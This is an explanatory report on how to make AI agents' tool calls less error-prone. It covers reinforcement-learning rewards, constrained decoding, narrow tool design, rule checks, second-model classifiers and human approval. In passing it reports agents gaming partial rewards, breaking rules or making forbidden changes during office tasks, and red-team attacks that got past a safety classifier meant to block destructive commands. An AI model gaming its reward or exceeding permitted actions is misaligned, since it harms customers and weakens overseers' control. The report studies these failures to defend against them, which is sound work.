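Here *f* is 1 if the output has the required format, and *n* is 1 if the tool name is correct. The term *k* is the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the argument names used and those needed, and *v* is the number of correct argument values. The reward ranges from −3 to 4.

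Zhang and colleagues use a binary reward:

binary reward = 1 if the format, the tool name and every argument are right, otherwise 0

Suppose the model writes four refund calls for the broken lamp, all in the right format and with the right tool and argument names:

| Sampled call | Graded reward | Advantage | Binary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five values right | 4.00 | +1.15 | 1 | +1.73 |
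| Amount 50 instead of 5000 | 3.14 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| A stranger's account | 3.14 | +0.23 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong order, amount and account | 1.43 | −1.61 | 0 | −0.58 |

Both rewards favour the right call most, but the graded reward also makes the model slightly more likely to pay a stranger, because that call scored above the group average. This effect should fade as the model improves, because once three of the four samples are right, the payment to a stranger scores below the average and becomes less likely.

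With a binary reward, the model learns nothing when all four calls in a group are wrong, because every score equals the average. If each call has a 5% chance of being right, all four are wrong in 81% of groups. A graded reward would still score calls with one mistake higher than calls with three.

Reinforcement learning beat imitation on the same data in both studies, but by very different margins. Qian and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.4% on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard after reinforcement learning and 36.5% after imitation. However, it had scored 42.0% before either kind of training, so the imitation baseline may have been poorly tuned. Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 83.2% against 82.7%, when the imitation examples included reasoning.

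### Why two ablations reached opposite conclusions

Each team also compared its reward with alternatives. Qian and colleagues found that finer grading was better. These are their overall leaderboard scores with the graded reward and with one that pays for correctness only if everything matches:

| Starting model | Graded | Everything must match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 53.0% | 51.4% |
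| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.1% | 36.0% |

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The model scored 84.8% when trained with the binary reward. Giving it 0.2 for the right format even when the call was wrong lowered the score to 83.7%, and giving it another 0.2 for the right function name lowered the score to 82.6%. They suspect that the model learned to earn these partial rewards without getting the call right.

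The most important difference is that Zhang and colleagues' partial rewards never gave credit for a correct argument value. Their experiment is evidence against rewarding format and tool names alone, but it provides little evidence about a reward like Qian's.

The format rules also differed. Zhang and colleagues required the model to write its reasoning in a set format to receive any reward. Dropping that requirement lowered the score by 2.9 points, a larger drop than either partial reward caused. Qian and colleagues rewarded format separately even in their strictest version, so a model could still earn the format point with a wrong call.

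The starting models and tasks matter too. On Qian and colleagues' test, the untrained 1.5B model scored 19.4%, less than half as much as the 7B model, so it would have earned a binary reward much less often. Their test also included requests that no available tool could handle, while Zhang and colleagues' average covered only single-turn requests that needed a call. For the 1.5B model, strict scoring did much of its damage on the unanswerable requests. The model correctly declined 12.2% of them, compared with 56.4% under the graded reward, but its accuracy on synthetic requests that needed a call hardly changed (76.4% against 78.0%). Llama, however, wrote worse calls under strict scoring, and its accuracy on those same synthetic requests fell from 74.4% to 52.0%.

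*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared the rewards more directly by training the 7B Qwen model on Qian's 4,000 examples with each one. The model scored 53.9% on the leaderboard with the binary reward and 57.7% with the graded one, so model size can't be the whole explanation. The amount of data might be part of it, since Zhang and colleagues prepared about 70,000 examples, and a rare signal is less of a problem when there are many examples.

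Liu and colleagues' own reward did best, at 59.6%. It is a gated reward, in which each part counts only if the earlier parts are right:

gated reward = 0.4 (right tool) + 0.3 (and exactly the right argument names) + 0.3 (and every value right)

The reward also includes a small term for format. In the lamp example, the right call would score 1 and the other three 0.7 each. After division by the standard deviation, their advantages are the same as under the binary reward, so training doesn't encourage the payment to a stranger. The gated reward gives extra guidance only when the sampled calls differ in their tools or argument names. If all four have a wrong value and everything else right, the model learns as little as it would from the binary reward.

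Liu and colleagues say the gate stops a call to the wrong tool from earning points for arguments that happen to match. That may not be new, because *ToolSample* (2025) describes Qian's reward as already checking argument names only when the tool is right. The clearer difference is that under Liu's reward, a call with one wrong value loses all the credit for values.

Rewarding models for correct argument values, as well as correct tool and argument names, raised accuracy on API-Bank, a test of tool use in conversations, from 69.5% to 72.2%. The gain came entirely from the hardest of the three levels, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 62.6%.

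Raising the weight on values from 0.3 to 0.6, however, lowered accuracy to 69.3%, the worst of the seven settings tested. Division by the standard deviation helps explain this. It cancels the weight in a group where only the values differ, so a larger weight changes nothing there. In mixed groups, a larger weight shrinks the difference in score between a wrong tool and a right one.

Choosing examples of suitable difficulty also makes uninformative groups rarer. Liu and colleagues repeatedly estimated how hard each example was for the current model, then trained mostly on examples of medium difficulty, plus some harder ones. With the binary reward, this raised the model's score from 53.9% to 57.4%.

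The same problem occurs when a model is very accurate. If it gets 99% of calls right, all four samples are right in 96% of groups. The samples in each of those groups get identical scores, so the model learns nothing from them, whether the reward is graded or binary.

### Training a model to repair a failed call

These rewards cover a single attempt. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, trained models to recover from a failed call. They took correct conversations and broke one call in each by swapping it with the next call, repeating a call, substituting another tool or corrupting an argument. A language model wrote the error message. Each example then continued with a short diagnosis and the original, correct call. Two people spent 18 days editing the diagnoses for about 5,000 examples.

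The reward is a weighted average of three scores: how closely the diagnosis resembles the reference, whether the calls match exactly (1 or 0), and how closely the final message resembles the reference. Missing or extra parts lower the reward. If it ends up near zero, the model instead gets a score for how closely its text as a whole resembles the reference, so it still has something to learn from. Training skips groups whose samples all score about the same.

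These are the shares of failed calls that the models repaired, where "five tries" means that at least one of five succeeded:

| Model | First try, before | First try, after | Five tries, before | Five tries, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.4% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.6% | 14.9% | 10.6% | 19.5% |

For Llama, an instruction to reflect raised the first-try rate to only 1.5%, and imitating the repairs raised it to 3.2%, so the reinforcement learning contributed to the improvement. The models also did better on ordinary multi-turn conversations, where Qwen2.5 rose from 11.0% to 14.9%.

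But even the best model failed to repair 85% of the calls on its first try, and the first try is the one that counts for a refund. Su and colleagues also gave every broken call an error message. A refund to the wrong account returns "succeeded", so a model trained this way would have no error message to diagnose.

### Rewards for the final state of a long task

Comparing calls with a reference works less well on long tasks, where different sequences can be equally good. *EnvFactory* (2026) gives the examples of lookups that an agent can make in any order and a `limit` argument that can take several values. Its reward therefore combines the match with the reference calls, the match with the correct final database and a penalty for length:

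reward = *α* × calls + (1 − *α*) × state − *γ* × length

Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained a 120-billion-parameter model without reference calls, in simulated companies with mail, calendars, tickets and files. Another model graded the final state of these services and the agent's reply. The reward was the share of requirements met, but it fell to zero or below if the agent changed something it should have left alone. This rule is similar to the mandatory checks in some benchmarks.

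On AutomationBench, a set of 600 office tasks built by another group, the agent passed every check on 27.5% of tasks, up from 14.8%. It broke at least one rule on 32.5% of them, down from 37.3%.

In one task, the agent had to send statements to clients with unpaid balances, following the company's policy. A message in the inbox set a minimum balance. The untrained model never opened the inbox and sent two statements, one for a balance below the minimum. The trained model read the message and sent only the correct statement. After training, the agent opened neither the inbox nor Slack in 41.2% of all tasks, down from 74.3%.

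Mehta and Chen also trained the same model on questions about PDF documents. That version's pass rate on AutomationBench also rose, from 13.5% to 21.5%, but it broke rules in 40.0% of tasks, up from 34.7%. An agent that gets further with a task has more chances to do something forbidden, so a higher pass rate doesn't by itself make it safer. The two versions learned from different tasks, so the penalty for forbidden changes may not be the only reason their results differ. Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks.

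*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports similar training for a smaller model, which made 16 attempts at each task on a simulated tool server. The model's score on the MCP-Atlas tool benchmark rose from 48 to 56. But a task passes at 75% coverage, so some passes may contain a wrong value.

For long tasks, the leading published approach seems to be to score the final state and cancel the reward if the model makes forbidden changes. For single calls, the gated reward did best in a direct comparison. The companies behind the strongest commercial models may use better designs that they haven't published.

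Some of the hardest decisions in a long task are about when not to make a state-changing call (a write). *Critical-State RL* (2026) trains on selected turns, such as one where the tool the agent needs is not available yet. It multiplies a score for making no write at that turn by a score for what happens afterwards, so a premature write scores zero. The program identifies writes by the tool's name and doesn't check whether the agent could undo them.

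### Finding the call that was to blame

Standard GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. This does less harm when the task is a single call. If four sampled refunds differ only in the account number, their advantages sum to zero, so the updates to the shared tokens roughly cancel and the account number gets most of the correction. Over a long task, the attempts soon diverge, and one wrong call can lower the probability of seven correct calls in the same attempt.

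*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) finds that the total credit on tool-call tokens can be negative, and adds a correction that brings it back to zero. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) scores the calls and the written summary separately, so a poor summary doesn't count against a good call. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trains a second model, called a critic, that turns a single pass-or-fail result into separate credit for each tool interaction.

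Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Of Errors and Echoes*, deal with errors that pass from one call to the next. A model judge sorts the agent's decisions into four types. The mistaken lookup of order A-7713 can illustrate them:

- Swapping the two digits is a *new error*, and training penalises it.
- Copying the $30 price is an *inherited consequence*, which gets no penalty of its own because nothing yet shows that the order is wrong.
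- If the customer then says that the lamp cost $50 and the agent refunds $30 anyway, that is a *missed correction*, which shares the penalty with the lookup.
- Finding the right order is a *successful correction* and earns credit.

The credit for a correction can't exceed a fixed share of the penalty for the original mistake. Otherwise the model could increase its reward by making mistakes and then fixing them.

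The method scored highest on five of six benchmarks at both model sizes tested. Its 8-billion-parameter model reached 49.2% on the leaderboard's multi-turn tasks, compared with 43.7% for the next best model, but led by only 0.4 points on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Other groups trained the competing models, some in their own environments, so the gaps may partly reflect different training data.

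Even this method gives the same correction to every token in a call, including the four right values next to the wrong one. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) scores argument values separately, but if training then adds those scores to a total for the whole attempt, the individual values still don't get separate corrections. A program that compares a call with its reference already identifies which value is wrong, so correcting only that value's tokens seems feasible.

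### Weighting errors by what they cost

A reward could in principle follow the expected-cost rule. For the $2,000 sofa, the model would receive a reward of 5 for a correct refund, 4 for asking a colleague, and −2,000 for paying a stranger.

Standard GRPO would remove most of the information about the size of a loss. If three of four sampled calls are right and the fourth sends money to a stranger, the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 whether the mistake costs $50 or $2,000, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the difference. Mehta and Chen leave out that division, so their version would preserve the size of the loss.

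Large penalties can destabilize training. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trained therapy chatbots rather than tool-using agents, tried several sizes of safety penalty. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 with no penalty and 0.13 with a penalty of 0.1, but penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable. A penalty 400 times the size of the ordinary reward would probably make it much more unstable.

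Expensive mistakes are also rare in a good model's samples. A model with 99.95% accuracy gets a sofa refund wrong about once in 2,000 attempts. Developers could make such mistakes more common in the samples by designing simulated tasks where they are easy to make, such as tasks with two customers whose account numbers are nearly identical.

The idea of penalising irreversible harm predates tool-using language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes earlier work that penalised agents for making some states unreachable. More recently, Diao and colleagues treat irreversible harm as twice as severe as reversible harm, although their comparison with other models doesn't show how much difference this makes.

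*RLVP* (2026) rewards the outcome and penalises harmful actions along the way. The penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold without a measurable change in task success. The agent also took about three times as many productive actions, so it wasn't avoiding harm by doing nothing. However, the small model rarely completed the tasks with or without the penalty.

The most direct test comes from *Don't Click That* (2026), which trained an evaluator to protect web agents from deceptive pages. The evaluator's training reward weights mistakes by severity. Removing that weighting raised the fatal error rate from 9.75% to 27.53%. A reward based purely on confidence achieved a similar pass rate to the severity-weighted reward but had a higher fatal error rate, 12.37%.

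That is good evidence that severity weights can change which mistakes a model makes. But the evaluator guards another agent's actions and doesn't fill in amounts or account numbers itself. No one seems to have published a test yet of a reward that penalises a wrong argument according to how much money it would lose.

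## Restricting what values a model can send

Training only makes wrong values less likely, but the software around the model can make some values impossible to send, either by blocking them while the model writes the call or by offering a tool whose parameters can't express them.

### How constrained decoding works

Constrained decoding blocks values one token at a time:

1. Before the model starts, the software compiles the tool's schema into a grammar, a set of rules for deciding whether a piece of text can still become a valid call.
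2. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.
3. The software sets the probability of every token that the grammar forbids to zero.
4. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%, picks a token, and returns to step 2 until the call is complete.

In the lamp case, suppose the model has just written `"amount":` and the schema requires an integer. If each number is a single token, the probabilities might look like this:

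| Next token | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 | 45% | 56% |
| 50 | 35% | 44% |
| A quotation mark, to begin "fifty" | 15% | 0% |
| A dollar sign | 5% | 0% |

The model is now more likely to send the right amount, but also more likely to refund fifty cents. The 20% risk of a visible error is gone, while the risk of a silent error has risen by nearly 10 percentage points. A harness that rejected invalid calls and sampled again would produce the same odds, although an error message might also lead the model to reconsider the units.

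Masking can even make the model write a wrong value that it otherwise wouldn't have. If the lamp cost $49.50 and the model begins to write `49.50`, the grammar blocks the decimal point. The model may then end the number at `49`, and the customer gets 49 cents. Without the mask, `49.50` would have failed the schema check.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the general formula. If *Zₜ* is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t*, then for any call that fits the schema

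P(call with masking) = P(call without masking) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ₙ)

The formula applies to every call the schema allows, right or wrong. No *Z* is larger than 1, so masking can't make any of these calls less likely, provided that the prompt, format and prior reasoning stay the same.

For the refund, the grammar guarantees that all five arguments are present, that the amount is an integer and that the currency is on the shop's list. It can also require a customer number to be "C-" followed by four digits, but C-2048 and C-2084 both fit that pattern, so it can't prevent the model from sending one instead of the other.

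Schema enforcement often can't cap a number, such as a refund amount. AWS enforces types, lists of options and text patterns, but not numerical minimums and maximums. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* explains that most of the company's SDKs remove such limits before sending the schema, so developers have to enforce a refund cap by checking the finished call. Anthropic originally advertised structured outputs with the words "No need to validate and retry tool calls", which is reasonable for types but not for values.

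### How much masking improves accuracy

Masking helps most when a model makes many format errors. *XGrammar-2* (2026), which presents a program for constrained decoding, tested it on the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard with Llama models from 2024. Every call fitted the schema once masking was on:

| Model | Fits the schema, without masking | Correct, without | Correct, with | Fits but wrong, without (calculated) | Fits but wrong, with (calculated) |
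|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.1% | 6.1% | 32.8% | 16.0% | 67.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.7% | 33.1% | 77.8% | 7.6% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.0% | 59.5% | 80.9% | 7.5% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.9% | 45.6% | 86.4% | 6.3% | 13.6% |

For the 70-billion-parameter model, about 85% of the calls that masking repaired seem to have become correct. The rest became valid but wrong, which doubled the share of errors that a schema check can't catch. For the smallest model, about two thirds of the repaired calls were still wrong. These are estimates, because *XGrammar-2* measures validity only when the model produces a call, and some of the remaining failures may be missing calls.

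Masking can help a strong current model much less. In the extraction test, it could have changed fewer than one in a hundred of GPT-5.4's responses, because the rest already fitted the schema.

Several earlier studies found that constraints made models reason worse. Nguyen and colleagues argue that most of those comparisons also changed the prompt or the output format. In one of their tests, a larger model extracted the final answer from the written reasoning of six smaller ones. Masking raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points when the prompt and the reasoning were held fixed. The task was a word puzzle, but the result supports letting a model reason freely and constraining only the tool call.

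### Constraints on calls to web services

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more demanding test. Models had to write JavaScript code that called Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets or Slack, with one task for each of 395 operations. In half of the experiments, the model had to choose the operation as well as the arguments. In the other half, the code it was given already contained the right operation.

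Maninger and colleagues turned each service's published specification into a grammar that narrows as the model writes. Once the model has chosen an operation, the grammar allows only that operation's arguments, and once it has written an argument's name, only values of the right type. The model can't close the list until every required argument is there. They also tested retrieval, which adds documentation for the five most relevant operations to the prompt. These are the average shares of correct calls for the open models:

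| Method | Model chooses the operation | Operation already given |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 13% | 26% |
| With retrieved documentation | 22% | About 26% |
| With constraints | 28% | 57% |

Constraints eliminated invented operations and arguments, as they must by design. The study reports an average gain of 209% when the model chooses the operation, although a rise from 13% to 28% is only about a doubling. The 209% figure evidently averages each model's relative gain, so models that started near zero affect it most.

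Unlike with the Llama models, constraints did not make valid but wrong calls more common. When the code already contained the operation, 98% of the unconstrained programs ran. About 26% were correct and 39% broke the specification, so the other 33% were valid but wrong. With constraints, 85% ran and 57% were correct, so 28% were valid but wrong. A likely reason is that a model restricted to real argument names often picks the one it needs.

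More programs failed to run because they were incomplete, crashed or timed out. These failures are fairly harmless, since a program that doesn't run sends nothing.

With retrieval, models tended to use whatever arguments the documentation listed, including ones the task didn't need. For example, Asana's `opt_pretty`, a formatting option meant for debugging, appeared in every retrieved description, and models often added it. Constraints don't prevent this, because the argument is valid. When the operation was already given, adding retrieval to constraints lowered average correctness by 14%.

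The grammar also didn't enforce numerical ranges. Google Calendar limits a page of results to 250 entries, but it states that limit only in a description. When Li and colleagues broke rules stated this way, the calls often failed silently.

Maninger and colleagues recommend constrained decoding unconditionally for this kind of work, which is a little too strong. On 28 further tasks from real GitHub code, 6 of 23 models did worse with constraints when they had to choose the operation. The open models were also old, and none had been trained to follow instructions. The study tested GPT-4o only without constraints because its weights aren't public.

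### When none of the allowed values is right

Masking is guaranteed not to hurt only if the schema allows the right answer. If the schema lists only dollars, euros and yen, and the customer paid in pounds, the model must either send a wrong currency or make no call.

Small models decline less often when they must choose from a list, even if the list includes a way to decline. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 200 requests, in English and in Korean. Each request was presented once with ten candidate tools that included a suitable one and once with ten unsuitable tools. The models either answered freely or had to write one of the ten tool names or "None".

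The constraint improved the choice of tool in all six combinations of model and language. But it clearly reduced correct refusals in four of the six, by up to 29.5 points, and clearly increased them in none. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy at declining English requests fell from 57.0% to 48.2%. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) found a similar trade-off. Restricting the tool names raised one model's accuracy at choosing a tool from 49.5% to 78.1%. But another model's reliability score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, probably because that model called a tool when none was suitable.

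A constraint meant for the final answer can also block tool calls. Some open models begin a call with a special tag, and *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) explains that a grammar for a JSON reply prevents them from generating this tag. If a shop's agent runs on such a model and must write every reply as JSON with a field for the refund's status, it could never issue the refund but would still have to fill in the field.

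These results come from small or open models, and larger ones may more reliably decline to make a call. Developers can reduce the risk by applying the grammar only after the model has decided to make a call.

### Listing the real options

A schema written for all customers has to accept any order number. After the harness has looked up this customer's orders, it can replace the open field with a list:

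- "floor lamp, $50.00 (A-7731)"
- "small lamp, $30.00 (A-7713)"
- "none of these"

The model can no longer invent an order or pick another customer's. Putting the description before the number also prevents the swapped digits that led to the $30 refund, because once the model has written "floor lamp", the grammar allows only A-7731. If the customer had bought two floor lamps, each label would also need a date or another detail to tell them apart.

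The model can still choose the wrong lamp, and the list will be out of date if the lookup returns old data. But a person reading the log can now see which product the agent refunded.

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that replacing long random identifiers with meaningful names, or even a simple numbered list, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks, but it gives no figures. Plain numbers are risky for refunds, because "2" can still be valid but refer to a different order after the list changes.

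### Arguments the model never sends

A list makes an argument safer, and leaving the argument out of the tool removes that chance of error. With the list above, the shop's code can fill in everything else:

| Argument | Who supplies it | Mistake the model can still make |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Code, from the login session | None |
| Order | Model, from the list | The wrong item |
| Amount | Code, from the price paid for that item | None beyond the wrong item |
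| Currency | Code, from the original payment | None |
| Destination account | Code, from the original payment | None |

The model now sends only `refund_item(item="floor lamp, $50.00 (A-7731)")`. It can no longer enter fifty cents, yen or a stranger's account by mistake. The code can still choose the wrong account, for example if an employee has one customer's session open while helping another, so this works only where the session reliably identifies the customer.

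Agents can get some of the same benefit by writing a short program instead of separate calls. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a feature that lets the model pass one tool's output straight to the next:

```python
order = get_order("A-7731")
issue_refund(order.id, order.lamp_price_cents)
```

The model never retypes the price, so it can't copy the wrong number from another order. In Anthropic's internal tests, the feature raised accuracy from 25.6% to 28.5% on one set of tasks and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another. These gains are modest, and the tests didn't isolate copying errors. However, if the model doesn't receive the order, it is less likely to detect that the price belongs to the wrong lamp.

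### Names, paths and defaults

The model has to supply some arguments itself, but their design can still make mistakes less likely. An amount named `amount_cents` shows its unit even if a harness cuts the description short. Anthropic similarly recommends `user_id` over `user`, because `user` could be a name, an email address or a number.

The best-known example of such a redesign is in Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024). A coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved out of the project's main folder. A relative path such as `src/main.py` depends on the current folder, which is an implicit argument. Anthropic changed the tool to require absolute paths, which start from the top of the file system, and found that the model then used it "flawlessly". The article gives no counts to support this, but the explanation is convincing because the change removed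 the dependence that caused the mistakes. Anthropic calls this approach "poka-yoke", a Japanese manufacturing term for making errors hard to commit.

A tool for Terraform could treat the state file the same way. If the agent at DataTalks.Club had needed to name the state file in its `terraform destroy` command, Grigorev would at least have seen which file it was using.

Risky defaults are easy to remove by making the argument required. For example, a shop can require an amount in its own refund tool to avoid Stripe's default of refunding the whole payment. But the model then has to write something even if it doesn't know the value. Anthropic's *Define tools* warns that its smaller Haiku models may infer missing values. It also describes two settings that together guarantee that the model calls a tool and that the inputs fit the schema. If a customer who bought two lamps mentions only "the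 lamp", a model with both settings on has to guess which one, unless one of its tools lets it ask.

### Showing the model example calls

A schema can define a date as text, but it doesn't show whether the service expects "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", or when to fill in an optional field. Since November 2025, Anthropic has let developers add example calls to a tool's definition. In Anthropic's illustration, a tool for support tickets has three example calls. The call for an urgent bug includes contact details and a deadline, the one for a feature request includes only the requester's name, and the one for an internal task has just a title. The model can infer from these examples how to format values and when to fill in optional fields.

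Anthropic reports that examples raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90% in internal testing, removing nearly two thirds of the errors. That is a large effect for a small change, but Anthropic hasn't described the tools, the model or the number of tests, and doesn't appear to have published a newer figure. An outside test on current models would be valuable.

Examples probably help most with conventions, such as the expiry times missing from the Redis calls in *Agent Seer*. They can't supply facts such as which lamp broke. They might also do harm if the model copies too much from them, as the models in Maninger's study did with `opt_pretty`. Varying the examples from a minimal call to a complete one, as Anthropic advises, should reduce that risk.

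Sometimes a better tool description is enough to correct a wrong argument. When Anthropic launched Claude's web search, Claude kept adding "2025" to its queries, which biased the results. Anthropic fixed this by rewriting the tool's description.

### What narrow tools cost

`refund_item` can't give a customer $20 for a scratched lamp that they want to keep, so the shop needs a second tool for partial refunds, and perhaps a third for shipping costs and a fourth for goodwill payments. Each new tool is another that the agent can choose by mistake, and some models already choose the wrong tool more often than they send a wrong argument.

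Tool descriptions also take up space in the model's context. In one example from Anthropic, the definitions of 58 tools from five services use about 55,000 tokens before the conversation starts. Anthropic reports that the most common failures are choosing the wrong tool and sending incorrect arguments, especially when tools have similar names, such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`.

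One remedy is to let the model search for tools and load only the few it needs. In Anthropic's tests with large collections of tools, this raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The newer model gained less because it was already more accurate with the full collection, so having many tools may reduce accuracy less than it used to.

Another remedy is to have fewer tools. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* reports that Claude Code has about 20 tools and that the bar for adding one is high. Anthropic also suggests merging related tools. For example, a single tool with an `action` argument can replace separate tools that create, review and merge a code change. This saves space, but the model still has to make the same choice. If it merges a change it should only have reviewed, it has now sent a wrong argument instead of calling the wrong tool.

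Merging tools therefore makes most sense for reads, where the agent can usually fix a wrong choice with another call. For writes that are hard to undo, a separate narrow tool is usually worth the extra space. The shop can then give the agent `refund_item` for everyday complaints and leave goodwill payments to an employee.

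## Checking calls before they run and undoing them afterwards

Even with a tool as narrow as `refund_item`, the model can pick the wrong lamp, and most tools are much broader. The shop can also check a call before it runs, and prepare to reverse or limit the damage if a wrong one gets through.

The mistaken lookup is a good test of such checks. The agent looked up order A-7713 instead of A-7731, so it now proposes to refund $30 for the small lamp instead of $50 for the broken one.

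The shop could put this call through rules written in code, a dry run, a second model and an employee's approval.

### Rules on values and state

A rule check compares the call with the shop's current records, which a schema can't do. Each rule stops a particular mistake:

| Mistake | Rule that stops it |
|---|---|
| 500000 cents, for an order of $180 | The amount is no greater than the unrefunded order total |
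| 18000 cents, the whole order | The amount is no greater than the price of the returned item |
| A stranger's account | The account is the one that paid for the order |
| Another customer's order | The order belongs to the customer |
| The small lamp instead of the broken one | None of these |

The $30 refund passes all of them, because its values match the wrong order.

Rules still catch many mistakes with little computation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested them on the airline tasks of τ²-bench. Before each write, a program read the database and checked, for example, whether the airline's policy allowed the customer to cancel that reservation. If a check failed, the program rejected the call and gave the agent a reason. This prevented a meaningful share of the silent failures, and the improvement held on a separate set of tasks.

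A program usually can't check everything in a written policy. For example, applying the rule "refund items damaged in transit" requires a judgement about a photograph. *LEANGUARD* (2026) turned the retail, airline and telecoms policies of τ²-bench into 45 rules for 43 tools, but covered only the parts that software can enforce when a call is made. People also had to review and correct the drafted rules.

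Strict rules can also block useful work. *NOMOS* (2026) replayed runs that had passed τ²-bench without rules, and counted the calls that its rules would have refused. The rules would have stopped 12 of 38 order cancellations in the retail tasks and 31 of 43 flight changes in the airline tasks. Some of these refusals would have been right, since a run can pass even though one of its calls broke the policy. But a shop should probably replay last month's refunds this way before it switches on a new rule.

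### Showing the effect first

A dry run works out what a call would change without changing it. For the proposed refund, it might return:

```text
Refund:     small lamp, $30.00
To:         ACC-9120, the account that paid
Remaining:  $0.00 on order A-7713
```

The call contains only numbers, but the preview contains the words "small lamp". Anyone who knows that the customer complained about a $50 lamp can now see the mistake.

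A preview stops a wrong call only if a person or a program acts on it. It can also go out of date, so the harness should recompute it just before the call runs and ask for approval again if it has changed.

There seems to be little research on dry runs by themselves, but there is some on approval prompts that lack one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains.

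### A second model

A second model can compare the call with the conversation, which is hard to do with rules. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes one that reads the dialogue before each call that changes data and, if it blocks the call, gives the agent instructions for fixing the problem. Such a model could detect that the agent was about to issue a refund when the customer had asked for a replacement.

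The share of errors a second model catches varies widely. In *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 checked plans for agents that act in a physical setting. Its objections were right 98% to 100% of the time, but it found only 62% to 68% of the errors. OpenAI's o4-mini found more errors but also rejected more valid actions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest recent test. In auto mode, a classifier checks the coding agent's calls and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test. Apollo Research, a safety company, also designed attacks to get past the classifier. The classifier missed 12% of these at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public.

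Those commands were clearly dangerous, though. A $30 refund looks harmless even when the order number is wrong, so a classifier that blocks 89% of destructive commands may catch far fewer of these errors.

### Why checks miss the same mistake

If the second model reads only the agent's conversation, it will probably approve the $30 refund, because it will treat the agent's false premise that this is the order with the broken lamp as evidence.

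A shop that stacks several checks benefits more when they miss different errors. Suppose its agent gets 1% of refunds wrong and each check catches 65% of those errors. If the checks fail independently, one leaves 0.35% of refunds wrong, two leave 0.12% and three leave 0.04%, which is just low enough for the $2,000 sofa. If they all miss the same errors, three checks leave 0.35% wrong, the same as one.

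Language models fall somewhere in between. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they tend to give the same wrong answer, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) found that copies of one model fail together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. When the copies had no hint about the right answer, most chose the option listed first. An agent and its checker could likewise both choose the first of two lamps listed, and their agreement would look like confirmation that it was the right one.

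Using different models helps a little. In the same study, four different Claude models all misread a situation in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of Opus. Giving the checker different evidence probably helps more. The harness could send the checker the customer's original complaint, a fresh list of their orders and the proposed call, but leave out the agent's conversation. The checker would then see that the customer had ordered two lamps and that only one cost $50.

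### Why people approve too readily

A person could catch the wrong lamp, but usually only by reading the approval request carefully, and Anthropic's data suggest that few people do. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. To measure attention, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

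Users are tempted to approve prompts without reading them because approving is nearly always right. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous, a user who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and saves hours. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do use their judgement when they have more to evaluate.

The results are bad enough that two weaknesses in the study don't change the conclusion much. The testers had none of their own code at risk, which may have made them more careless than usual, and Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default. People also added little to the classifier. They stopped 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, but would have stopped about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Using both would have blocked 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

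Better prompts make a larger difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions, often in a way the last call didn't reveal. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into "report.csv" and later asks to send that file to the auditor, a request in which the tool, recipient and file name all look fine.

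| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
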